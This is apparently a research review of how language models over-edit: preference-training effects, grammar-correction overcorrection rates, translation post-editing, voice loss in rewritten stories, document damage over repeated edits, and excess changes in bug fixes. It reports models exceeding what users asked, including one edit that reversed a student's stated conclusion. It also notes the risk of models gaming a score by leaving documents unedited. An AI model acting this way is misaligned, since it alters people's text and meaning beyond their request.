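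Displacement could also undermine the obvious fix, which is to add no-change pairs. Each of these pairs prefers a copy of the input to an unnecessary edit, and the two are usually similar. Training a model to keep "He has lived in Leeds since 2010" rather than change it to "He has been living in Leeds since 2010" could make both sentences less likely, and the probability would again go to other edits. The refusal experiment followed a similar pattern. The developers wanted the model to refuse more often, both outputs in most pairs were refusals, and the model ended up refusing less often.

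### Would a fixed margin or a supervised term help?

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed a method called IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) to stop the runaway gap. Where DPO always favours a wider gap between the outputs, IPO aims at a fixed one:

loss = ( log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) − 1/(2β) )².

IPO penalizes overshooting its target gap of 1/(2β) as much as falling short of it. For a model that can't tell sound inputs from flawed ones, the best gap with a share s of no-change pairs is (1 − 2s)/(2β), which stays finite even when s is zero. With β at 1 and no no-change pairs, the model from the earlier example would still leave a sound sentence alone 85% of the time, whereas at DPO's optimum it would never do so. With β at 0.1, the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of editing by 148, and the model would leave the sentence alone only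 about 6% of the time. IPO therefore limits the bonus for editing but doesn't remove it, and the limit can be very high when β is small.

IPO does not prevent displacement either. Berger and colleagues chose it for their post-edits because the post-edit is always preferred in such data. Used alone on the German data, it made both the post-edit and the machine translation less likely. They suggest that lowering the probability of the machine translation may have lowered that of the post-edit too. They also suspect that one target gap may not suit every pair. When two translations have no words in common, the gap can be spread over all their tokens, but when they share a long opening, it has to come from the few tokens that remain. In the library pair, most of it would have to come from "goes" and "go".

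The other common remedy adds a supervised term, which raises the probability of the chosen text directly, as imitation training does. The result is sensitive to the term's weight. In the calculations by Cho and colleagues, a weight of 0.01 or 0.1 did not fix DPO's faults, a weight of 1 gave the intended behaviour, and a weight of 10 pulled the model far from its starting point. With a β of 0.1, even a weight of 1 is large, because the supervised term then pushes the chosen text's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. In their Qwen experiment, this drove that probability towards 100% and moved the model away from its starting point.

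Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, is milder and adds a penalty only when the chosen text becomes less likely than it was at the start. Cho and colleagues found that it prevented this fall but sometimes barely raised the chosen text's likelihood. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, train on pairs that are deliberately similar. They take a correct step in a mathematical solution, have the model introduce an error by changing about ten tokens, and mark the damaged version as rejected. Much as in DPO-Positive, their supervised term acts only while the correct version is less likely than it was under the starting model. Together with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the MATH benchmark from 52.2% to 59.9%, so near-identical pairs can be useful if the developer guards against displacement.

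In one-sided edit data, every chosen text is an edit, so a supervised loss term on the chosen text makes only edits more likely. This term can teach a model to leave text alone only if the training data also includes inputs that editors approved without changes, with the same text in the prompt and as the target.

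## How often do language models correct sentences that were already correct?

Grammar correction offers good evidence on needless edits because researchers have large collections of sentences reviewed by human correctors, who left many unchanged. Whether a sentence counts as already correct depends on the standard. Under the minimal-edit standard, a corrector fixes grammar, spelling and punctuation but otherwise keeps the writer's wording. Under the fluency standard, the corrector may also replace words and rearrange clauses until the text sounds native. "The food was good and the people were good too" needs no minimal edit, but a fluency editor might prefer "The food was good, and so were the people". Karpo and Chernodub (2026) point out in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* that minimal edits suit teaching, where learners are supposed to revise their own mistakes and keep their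 own meaning.

F0.5, the usual score for correctors, belongs to a family of scores that combine precision P and recall R:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

β sets how many times as important recall is as precision. At β = 0.5 the score becomes 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R). Favouring precision suits learners, because a false correction may teach them a wrong rule.

Precision falls both when a model repairs a real error badly and when it edits a sentence that had no error, so a precision figure alone doesn't show how often models change correct sentences.

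### How many correct sentences do current models change?

Karpo and Chernodub tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1-Pro and four smaller models on BEA-2019, a benchmark consisting mostly of learners' essays. Their simplest prompt instructed the models to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy any sentence that had none, but precision was still often below 45%. A stricter prompt, with instructions to make minimal edits and not paraphrase, raised F0.5 for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, where it made almost no difference. It also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points.

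They also counted the sentences that each model left untouched, so we can calculate the minimum share of correct sentences that each model changed. *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64.3% of the sentences in the BEA-2019 development set contain an error, so 35.7% need no edit. Gemini 3.1-Pro, with detailed minimal-edit instructions and one sentence per prompt, left only 33.8% untouched. Even if it edited every flawed sentence, it must have changed at least 5% of the correct ones. The true rate is probably higher, because some of the untouched sentences must have had errors that the model missed. If it left one flawed sentence in ten untouched, for example, it changed about 23% of the correct ones.

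The models changed fewer sentences when many were put into one prompt. With 120 sentences at a time, Gemini 3.1-Pro left 50.5% untouched. Only 35.7% were already correct, so it must have left at least 23% of the flawed sentences uncorrected. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, left 80.7% untouched, including at least 70% of the flawed ones. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that long prompts spread the model's attention too thinly for stylistic rewriting, but they didn't test this. The three strongest models got their best F0.5 at a moderate 15 sentences per prompt.

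With 15 sentences per prompt and heavily refined instructions, Gemini 3.1-Pro reached 82.3% precision on the BEA-2019 test set, up from about 53% with the plain prompt. Its F0.5 of 78.3 was within half a point of the best single model trained specifically for the task. Much of the over-correction users see therefore seems avoidable without retraining, though few users will write such careful instructions.

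*CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese professional writing with both language and factual errors, directly measures edits to error-free text. DeepSeek-V3.2, using a method that retrieves reference material, made 1.154 edits per 100 characters in text that needed none. That is more than the 0.72 edits per 100 characters needed in the part of the benchmark with the most errors. An agent set-up made 0.391 edits per 100 characters of error-free text, compared with 1.094 for a comparison method. These figures measure the density of edits rather than the share of correct sentences changed, and a few heavily rewritten passages could account for many of the edits.

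### Are the extra edits really wrong?

An edit counts as false if it doesn't appear in the human correction, called the reference. Most data sets have only one or two references per sentence, but *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that even short sentences have over a thousand valid corrections on average. Some edits counted as over-corrections must therefore be good edits that are missing from the references.

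In an early study, *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accepted any output from GPT-3.5 that was grammatical and kept the meaning, even if it changed parts that had nothing wrong with them. Human judges passed 92.4% of 500 English sentences when the prompt had no examples and 94.6% when it had some. This suggests the model rarely did damage, but because harmless changes were allowed, the results don't show how many changes were needless.

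The more recent *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned GPT-4o's corrections with the reference in 1,730 cases where the two differed. Judges preferred GPT-4o's version in 35.6% of cases and the reference in 26.2%, and rated the two equally valid in 38.2%. They therefore judged GPT-4o's version at least as good as the reference in about 74% of these cases, all of which the usual scoring would have marked down.

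I don't think this shows that 74% of over-corrections are harmless, let alone useful. If the reference leaves a sentence unchanged and the model swaps one good phrase for another, the two versions are equally valid, but the edit was still unnecessary. The model had also already learned some restraint, since fine-tuning had raised its F0.5 from 45.9 to 66.0 on the BEA-2019 development set, so an ordinary chatbot's extra edits might be worse.

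The choice of judges may matter too. Two other language models judged every case first, and people settled the 36% on which the models disagreed. The published percentages imply that the two models agreed that GPT-4o was better in 31% of all cases and that the reference was better in 20%. People judged most of their cases to be ties, and they preferred the reference slightly more often than GPT-4o (6.5% of all cases against 4.7%). This difference is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that the model judges were biased, because people settled only the harder cases.

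Zhan and colleagues set a stricter test, counting an edit as valid only if the result is grammatical, keeps the meaning and is more fluent than the original. They instruct model judges to reject synonym swaps that bring no clear improvement. By this test, changing "He has lived in Leeds since 2010" to "He has been living in Leeds since 2010" would not be a valid edit.

Their data set has 2,797 single edits, of which 1,459 are valid. They accepted 835 of those without a check because the edits came from references in a fluency benchmark. Of the 1,962 edits that experts judged, only 624, or 32%, passed. That figure can't serve as an error rate for language models, because the edits came from people's corrections and revisions. It does show how much the answer depends on whether an edit must improve the text or only avoid making it worse.

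People don't seem to penalize over-correction by a fixed amount. Zhan and colleagues built a scoring formula with a separate weight for bad edits to text that was already correct, where a weight of 1 treats them like any other bad edit. The weight that made the scores best match human rankings of correction systems ranged from 0 to 1.81, depending on the texts and on whether people had judged single edits or whole sentences.

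### Filtering out needless edits afterwards

If a model makes a needed correction every time but rewords the sentence differently on each attempt, comparing several attempts should help separate the two. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested this idea in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. They sampled eight corrections of each sentence from one model, kept only the edits that appeared in some minimum number of samples, and applied those edits to the original sentence. If no edit met the minimum, the sentence stayed unchanged.

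They chose the minimum separately for each model and benchmark, using development data. The table compares this method with the model's single most likely output on two English test sets: CWEB-G, which has the fewest errors of the English sets they used, and JFLEG, which accepts fluency edits.

| Model and test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CWEB-G | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
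| Gemma-2-9B, CWEB-G | 29.4 → 40.8 | 63.9 → 52.1 | 33.0 → 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, CWEB-G | 36.0 → 42.0 | 53.5 → 46.8 | 38.5 → 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JFLEG | 65.6 → 67.2 | 59.8 → 59.2 | 64.3 → 65.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, JFLEG | 72.5 → 69.1 | 65.0 → 66.1 | 70.8 → 68.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, JFLEG | 76.7 → 73.6 | 59.4 → 60.5 | 72.5 → 70.6 |

Before voting, Llama had a precision of 0.198 and a recall of 0.615 on CWEB-G, which gives an F0.5 of 0.229. For every 100 edits the text needed, the model made about 62, plus another 249 that were not in the reference. After voting, it made 33 of the needed edits and 54 others.

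This trade raised F0.5, but it also removed almost half of the correct edits. F2, which weights recall twice as heavily as precision, would fall from about 43 to 34. On JFLEG, where rewording is welcome, F0.5 rose by only about one point for Llama and fell by about two for the other models.

Llama sometimes added irrelevant text after the corrected sentence. Voting removes this text too, so some of the model's improvement may have little to do with making fewer unnecessary corrections. In one example, its ordinary output corrected "the semester start" to "the semester starts", changed "travelling" to the American spelling, and added unrelated text. When Goto and colleagues required seven votes out of eight, only the first change remained.

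On CWEB-G, all three models did best when edits were kept only if they appeared in all eight samples. Even then, about six in ten of Llama's remaining edits were missing from the reference. Some of those were surely valid, but much over-correction still seems to be consistent across samples. Voting can't remove an edit that the model makes every time, and a general preference for editing could well produce such edits.

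A trained filter could in principle catch those edits too. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), Park, Do and Lee deliberately cause over-correction and then undo the excess edits, a method they call PoCO. They told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could and removed an instruction to preserve the sentence structure. A smaller model, T5, then used the original sentence and GPT-3.5's version to write the final correction.

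They trained T5 towards two targets for each sentence. One was the full human correction. The other kept only the GPT-3.5 edits that matched it and restored the original wording everywhere else. If GPT-3.5 had changed a correct sentence, both targets were the original sentence, so T5 learned to undo the change.

On the BEA-2019 test set, GPT-3.5's aggressive corrections had a precision of 51.9% and a recall of 69.4%. When the larger of two T5 models pruned these corrections, precision rose to 78.0% and recall fell only to 67.8%, lifting F0.5 from 54.6 to 75.7. The method did less well on CoNLL-2014, another set of learners' essays, where it scored an F0.5 of 65.1, below several older systems. Still, the BEA-2019 result shows that a corrector can search widely for errors without passing every change on to the user if a later step is trained to reject edits.

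### What happens when the untouched sentence always loses

Liang and colleagues tried to teach restraint through preference pairs, and one of their side experiments used one-sided edit data. They first trained LLaMA2-7B to imitate human corrections, then used it to generate ten corrections for each of 34,308 training sentences. The human correction was the chosen output, and the rejected output was whichever of the ten differed most from it.

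Under this rule, the unchanged sentence is often the chosen output. Only 66.3% of the training sentences contain errors. For the rest, the human "correction" is the sentence itself, so the rejected output is the most heavily altered sample. These no-change pairs number roughly 11,600, about a third of the data, although the paper doesn't single them out. An unchanged sentence can also be rejected, if it contains an error and the model's sample furthest from the human correction is a plain copy of it.

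Ordinary DPO on these pairs changed little. Over-corrections on BEA-2019 went from 1,441 to 1,450, so including no-change pairs was not enough to reduce them in this experiment. Liang and colleagues suspected that the few edited words had too little influence among the many shared ones, so they gave them more weight. In their method, Edit-wise Preference Optimization (EPO), the first token of each edited stretch counts eight times as much as an unedited token, and the other tokens in the stretch count four times as much. EPO also requires the chosen output to win by a set margin. It reduced over-corrections from 1,441 to 1,111, while missed corrections rose slightly, from 1,918 to 1,945.

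They then repeated the training with other rejected outputs, including the unchanged source sentence. The table gives the results on the BEA-2019 test set.

| Training | Rejected output | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 73.53 | 67.60 | 72.26 |
| DPO | Furthest of ten samples | 73.73 | 68.19 | 72.55 |
| EPO | Furthest of ten samples | 77.35 | 65.87 | 74.75 |
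| EPO | Random sample | 75.77 | 66.65 | 73.75 |
| EPO | Untouched source | 33.77 | 69.85 | 37.67 |

Precision fell sharply after training on preference pairs in which the source was always rejected. For every 100 edits the text needed, the model made about 24 wrong edits after imitation training and about 137 after training on these pairs. Recall rose by only two points. Liang and colleagues conclude that such pairs may lead a model to correct its input blindly.

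In this version, the correct sentences taught the model nothing because both sides of their pairs were identical. Every pair that did have an effect penalized copying. This is strong evidence that one-sided edit data can cause severe over-correction. It goes further than the theoretical argument because the model had learned to copy correct sentences during imitation training and seems to have largely stopped doing so.

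The experiment leaves some doubt about what caused the low precision. Using the source as the rejected output removed the no-change pairs, but it also made the two sides of the remaining pairs more alike, which can itself cause problems in DPO-style training. EPO's heavy weights on edited words may have amplified the damage. The human-written text on the chosen side was probably not the problem, because precision was again very low, at 39.8%, when Liang and colleagues replaced the human correction with the model's own closest sample and still rejected the source. A cleaner test would reject the source for flawed sentences but keep the no-change pairs for correct ones. The model was also small and dated from 2023, and the team updated only about 1% of its parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

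### A reward model that can prefer the original

Li and Wan (2026), in *Edit-Aware Reward Modeling for Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, trained a reward model to favor restrained editing. They sampled eight corrections of each sentence and formed up to ten pairs from them. In each pair, the chosen output is the one fewer character edits away from the human correction.

Under this rule, the unchanged sentence can be either the preferred or the rejected output. If the original is correct, a copy matches the reference exactly and ranks above any altered version among the samples. If the original has an error, a copy ranks below a good correction but above a rewrite that strays further from the reference. These comparisons therefore limit any general reward for editing.

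The resulting scores seem sensible in one of their examples, a Chinese sentence with two faults. The full correction scored 2.30, a version with one fault repaired 1.48, the unchanged sentence −0.86 and a free rewrite −6.47. An earlier reward rule, which checked only for an exact match with the reference, gave the last three zero, so training with it did not favour leaving such a sentence alone over rewriting it badly.

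In another example, the original sentence lacked a preposition. One candidate added it but also dropped an optional particle. The reward model scored this candidate 0.66 and the unchanged sentence 2.06, though a user would probably prefer the corrected sentence. Training on scores like these could teach a model to leave errors uncorrected.

Li and Wan used the reward model to train a corrector by reinforcement learning and compared it with one trained on the exact-match rule. On FCGEC, a Chinese benchmark, precision rose from 60.7% to 69.0%, recall fell from 47.0% to 42.4%, and F0.5 rose by four points. DPO on the same preference pairs was only slightly better than imitation training, much as it had been for Liang and colleagues. The high precision may mean that the corrector learned when not to edit, as Li and Wan conclude, but it could also come from fewer bad repairs of flawed sentences.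 They don't report separately how often the corrector changed sentences that were already correct.

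## Do models change too much when they rewrite text or polish translations?

People who correct machine translations fix the same mistakes again and again, so researchers have tried to automate the corrections, a task called automatic post-editing. Chatterjee (2019), in *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation*, attributes over-correction to the way these systems rewrite the whole sentence instead of fixing individual errors, which means they can change correct words too. The editor then has more work if the new word is wrong. Even a synonym that serves the reader just as well counts as an error under the usual scoring, as it does in grammar correction.

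These two cases are hard to tell apart, even in Chatterjee's own example. The English sentence was "All values, even primitive values, are objects". A translation system produced "alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte", and the post-editing system changed this to "Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte". The human reference began "Bei allen Werten" and kept "handelt es sich um". It differs from the draft by four word edits and from the post-edited sentence by eight, and the thesis presents the case as an over-correction that added errors. But the draft is ungrammatical German, while the post-edited sentence is correct and means the same as the English. The edit counts as harmful only because the reference repairs the sentence differently.

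### The do-nothing baseline

In 2015 the machine translation conference WMT began an annual contest in automatic post-editing. Each system competes with a "do-nothing" baseline, which returns every draft unchanged. The main measure is the translation edit rate (TER), roughly the number of word edits per 100 words that separate a text from the human editor's version, so lower is better. *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues, 2019) gives results for several rounds. The early drafts came from phrase-based systems, which assembled translations from short stored phrases, and the later ones came from neural networks.

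| Contest | TER of the untouched draft | Change made by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 English-German, phrase-based | 24.76 | −3.24 |
| 2017 English-German, phrase-based | 24.48 | −4.88 |
| 2017 German-English, phrase-based | 15.55 | −0.26 |
| 2018 English-German, phrase-based | 24.24 | −6.24 |
| 2018 English-German, neural | 16.84 | −0.38 |
| 2019 English-German, neural | 16.84 | −0.78 |
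| 2019 English-Russian, neural | 16.16 | +0.43 |

The quality of the draft seems to matter more than the technology that produced it. The German-English drafts of 2017 were phrase-based but already good, and the best system barely improved them. When drafts are good, a system has fewer corrections to learn from and fewer to make. There are also more sentences where any edit can only lower the score. In the English-Russian test set, 61.4% of the drafts matched the human version exactly, compared with 25.2% in the English-German set.

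No system scored better than the unedited drafts on English-Russian. Researchers at Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy had tried to prevent over-editing by labeling each draft with a prediction of whether it needed no, light or heavy editing. Their main entry still scored 19.34, about three points worse than the unedited drafts.

The English-German systems changed between 4% and 39% of the test sentences, while human editors had changed about 75%. The top entry, from the translation company Unbabel, changed 366 of 1,023 sentences, improving 187 and making 110 worse by TER. The runner-up, from Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, changed only 207, improving 127 and making 41 worse. Their overall scores were almost the same, so a system that changed fewer sentences could do about as well if a larger share of its changes were improvements.

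Chatterjee and colleagues also checked whether the scoring penalized good edits. They rescored the English-German outputs with a second, independently written translation as an extra reference, which should reduce the penalty for some valid rewordings. The untouched drafts gained 0.57 points, and the edited versions gained 0.46 on average. If most of the needless edits had been acceptable alternatives, the edited versions should have gained more than the drafts. The test is weak, though, because one extra translation covers few of the ways to word a sentence.

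### LangMark: fewer edits than the linguists made, but often the wrong ones

Large language models later took over this task, and *LangMark* (2025) tested eight of them against a strong baseline. Its data set has 206,983 English segments from the software company Smartsheet's marketing material, with machine translations into seven languages and corrections by professional linguists. The translation system had been tuned to Smartsheet's texts, and its drafts were closer to the linguists' versions than those of Google Translate or DeepL.

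Each model received the English segment, the draft, 20 similar segments with their approved translations, and a note that the draft might need no changes. The score was chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the linguist's version, with 100 as a perfect match.

According to the paper's text, every model except GPT-4o failed to improve on the untouched drafts, but the paper's scores are less negative than that description. The averages below weight all seven languages equally.

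| Model | Average chrF compared with no editing | Languages improved, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.85 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.52 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.17 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.03 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.29 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | −1.73 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.02 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.66 | 0 |

Four of the eight models made the drafts worse in nearly every language, and the other four had mixed or modestly good results. As in the WMT contests, the gains came mostly where the drafts were weak. GPT-4o added 3.7 points in Japanese, where the drafts scored 70. In Portuguese, where the drafts scored 89, all eight models made them worse.

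Even the most active of the losing models made fewer edits than the linguists. *LangMark* also compares which segments the models changed with those the linguists changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more of the segments that needed work than GPT-4o did, but it also edited many that the linguists had left alone, and a smaller share of the segments it changed needed work. So a model can over-edit some segments and still under-edit the data set as a whole.

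The models probably couldn't have guessed some of the edits they missed, because the linguists had glossaries, style guides and lists of terms to leave in English, while the models had only their 20 examples. The models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

### Scoring quality instead of closeness to the editor

A measure that doesn't depend on one human version avoids penalizing valid rewordings, but it can reward needless ones. The 2025 WMT contest ranked post-editing systems by COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translation quality. The systems received quality estimates with each draft, but Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that making minimal edits was still hard. The winning system translated the source again instead of editing the draft.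 Quality scores often rose while the text moved further from the human translation.

The organisers therefore also calculated a gain-to-edit ratio, which divides the improvement in COMET by the amount of text changed. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio for a system that corrects its own output when a quality estimate is low. In the setting that altered the most sentences (580 of 1,012), the median ratio was positive (+0.0048) but the mean was negative (−0.0019). The typical correction helped a little, but a minority of large rewrites with little or no benefit lowered the average.

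Automatic post-editing does better in direct ratings, where it improved translations more often than it made them worse. In an internal comparison in *LocQE* (2026), which concerns the translation of products and their documentation for other markets, the AI post-edit rated above the raw machine translation in 43% of cases and below it in 26%. The final human version rated above the AI post-edit in 52% of cases and below it in 23%.

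### What happens to people's own prose

A translation can be checked against its source text, but when someone asks a chatbot to improve a personal story, the wording itself may be what they wanted to keep. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, under each of three prompts. The prompts asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply to rewrite it.

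Under the first prompt, all three models shifted each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Commas rose by 67%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. In one story about a break-up, "I'm absolutely broken" became "I am absolutely broken". The rewrites also lost much of the style that made each story recognisable. A program that matched rewrites to their originals by style was right for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

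A plain request to rewrite changed the texts about as much as a request to improve them, so the word "improve" did not trigger the changes. Van Nuenen compared the prompts using Cohen's d, which divides a change by the typical variation between texts. Values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. The average was 1.11 for the request to improve and 1.16 for the plain request to rewrite.

These changes are stylistic, and the study offers little evidence that they harmed meaning. It compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Originals and their rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. But a rewrite that reversed one important sentence could still score high, and some of the stylistic changes border on changes in content. Words such as "because"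 became rarer and phrases such as "looking back" became more common, so a story could lose its stated reasons and gain a tone of hindsight that the writer never expressed.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, make the stronger claim that models change what people mean. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after an expert commented on each one. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the same first drafts, usually with the same comments, so their revisions can be compared with the students' own.

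The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, whereas the students' changes went in many directions. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, while the students usually changed the frequency of any given word class by less than 5%. The students are a useful but imperfect comparison, because some may have ignored good advice or run out of patience.

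The clearest harm to meaning appears in individual examples. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude was asked to edit for grammar but changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and contradicts the rest of the sentence. Abdulhai and colleagues describe such changes as frequent but don't count them.

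Their embedding results can't show how often editing harms meaning. They interpreted a shift in embeddings as a change in meaning, while van Nuenen used an embedding model from the same family and interpreted high similarity as a sign that meaning had survived. Embeddings reflect topic, tone and wording together, so neither interpretation is secure. To count the harm, people would have to compare the claims in each text before and after editing.

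Another widely reported result, a rise of nearly 70% in essays that took no side, comes from a separate experiment in which 100 people wrote about money and happiness. It concerns participants who chose to have a model write much of their essay, so it doesn't measure how a model edits a finished text.

### Do models obey a request for light edits?

Abdulhai and colleagues say that meaning shifts even when models make only minimal edits, and van Nuenen repeats the claim. But the prompt for the "minimal" results was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so a model that rewrote the whole essay at the same length was following its instructions.

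Their grammar prompt is a fairer test because its instruction was to revise the essay for grammar. Without the expert's comments, it produced shifts of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini on one embedding measure. The "minimal" prompt produced shifts of 0.347 and 0.240, about nine and five times as large. On a second embedding measure, the grammar shifts for all three models were between 0.010 and 0.013. When the models also received the expert's comments, the shifts for Gemini and GPT-5 mini roughly tripled. Those comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, which conflicted with the instruction to revise for grammar, so some of the extra change probably came from trying to follow the advice.

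Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tests a way to estimate how much of a set of peer reviews a language model wrote or substantially changed.

When ChatGPT was asked to correct only typos and grammar in a set of reviews, the estimate of substantial rewriting rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant. This suggests that ChatGPT mostly kept to proofreading, though the method would miss a handful of needless word swaps.

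A request to preserve the writer's voice works less well. In van Nuenen's study, it reduced the average change in style by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. The models added fewer emotional words and long words, but still removed first-person pronouns almost as much. GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more contractions than the original writers. The request may work less well than "fix the grammar" because the model has to decide what the writer's voice consists of, whereas a grammar request specifies which changes to make.

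There is the least evidence about texts that are already good. None of these studies of prose gave a model a text that judges had declared finished and checked whether the model left it unchanged. The prompts also asked for an improvement or a rewrite, so returning the original would have looked like a refusal. The closest evidence comes from translation, where most of the models in *LangMark* largely preserved segments that needed no edits, but a few often changed them. Unlike the prose prompts, the *LangMark* prompt explicitly allowed the model to change nothing.

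### Damage over repeated edits

A small error matters more if a document passes through a model many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Each model got an editing task and then, in a fresh session, the task that undoes it. For example, a model would split a ledger into one file per type of expense and later merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original document. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program compared the result with the original.

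| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. The program ignores harmless differences such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg, so these losses reflect damage to content rather than changes of style. About 80% of the total loss came from severe errors, defined as drops of at least ten points in a single round trip. The documents usually survived several rounds almost intact and then lost a large piece at once, rather than losing content gradually through many small, needless changes.

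Models damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving it tools to edit files and run code should have let it leave most of the text untouched, but this lowered its main score from 71.5 to 68.3. With 100 edits, its score fell to 58.7. Models did much better on code, and 17 of the 19 preserved Python files without loss. Models have also improved quickly. The version of GPT-4o in the test, from 16 months before GPT-5.4, scored only 14.7.

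These figures measure mistakes in requested edits, many of them difficult, so they aren't evidence of a preference for editing. A model with no such preference could still lose a line when merging ten files. The scoring favours inaction, since a model that ignored both instructions would return the original document and get full marks. Laban and colleagues checked that the models attempted the tasks, and they warn that a model trained on this score alone could learn to leave every document unedited.

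## How much more code than necessary do models change when they fix a bug?

Over-editing is easier to measure in code than in prose, partly because tests show whether a repair works. Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark with a reference solution and tests for each problem. They damaged each solution with one or two small faults, such as "<" changed to "<=", an index shifted by one, or "max" swapped for "min", and kept the damaged program only if it failed its tests. The smallest fix is to undo the damage, which takes a single-token change in half of the problems and never touches more than two lines.

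Their measure, excess edit distance, is how much further the model moved from the broken program than it had to:

excess = d(broken program, model's repair) − d(broken program, smallest fix)

Here d is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program into the other, divided by the token count of the longer one. Comments and formatting don't count.

If a function of 100 tokens, about the typical length in the benchmark, has one wrong operator, the smallest fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model corrects the operator but also adds 50 tokens of input checks, it makes 51 edits and its version has 150 tokens. Its distance is therefore 51/150, or 0.34, and its excess is 0.33.

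Zhu and colleagues calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the tests, since a tiny edit that fixes nothing deserves no credit. The measure agrees well with human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models wrote them. A majority found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of the decided cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%.

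### What a plain request produces

The plain request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." Across 50 settings (many models appear twice, with and without extended reasoning), the mean excess was 0.195, or about 25 unneeded tokens in the 100-token example. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request lowered the mean excess to 0.131, or about 15 unneeded tokens, and raised first-try success by 2.3 points to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 settings. Both requests contain the word "complete", which may invite additions, so that word can't explain the difference between them.

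The table shows some of the models with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, asked to preserve code | Pass rate, plain request | Pass rate, asked to preserve code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.08 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
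| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |

The models that changed the least code also tended to pass most often, so changing more than necessary doesn't seem to help on these tests. GPT-5.4 gained almost nine points when asked to preserve the code, which suggests that some of its rewriting was causing failures.

The amount of code models change varies a lot, even on the same bug. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair of a one-line bug came from a comparison of 20 models with five attempts each. Among the models whose attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, and the newest releases did not always insert the fewest.

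Excess also varies widely from one repair to the next, which a mean doesn't show. In a larger set of 8,195 working repairs from five leading models, about a third were no larger than the smallest fix, and about 6% had an excess of 0.5 or more.

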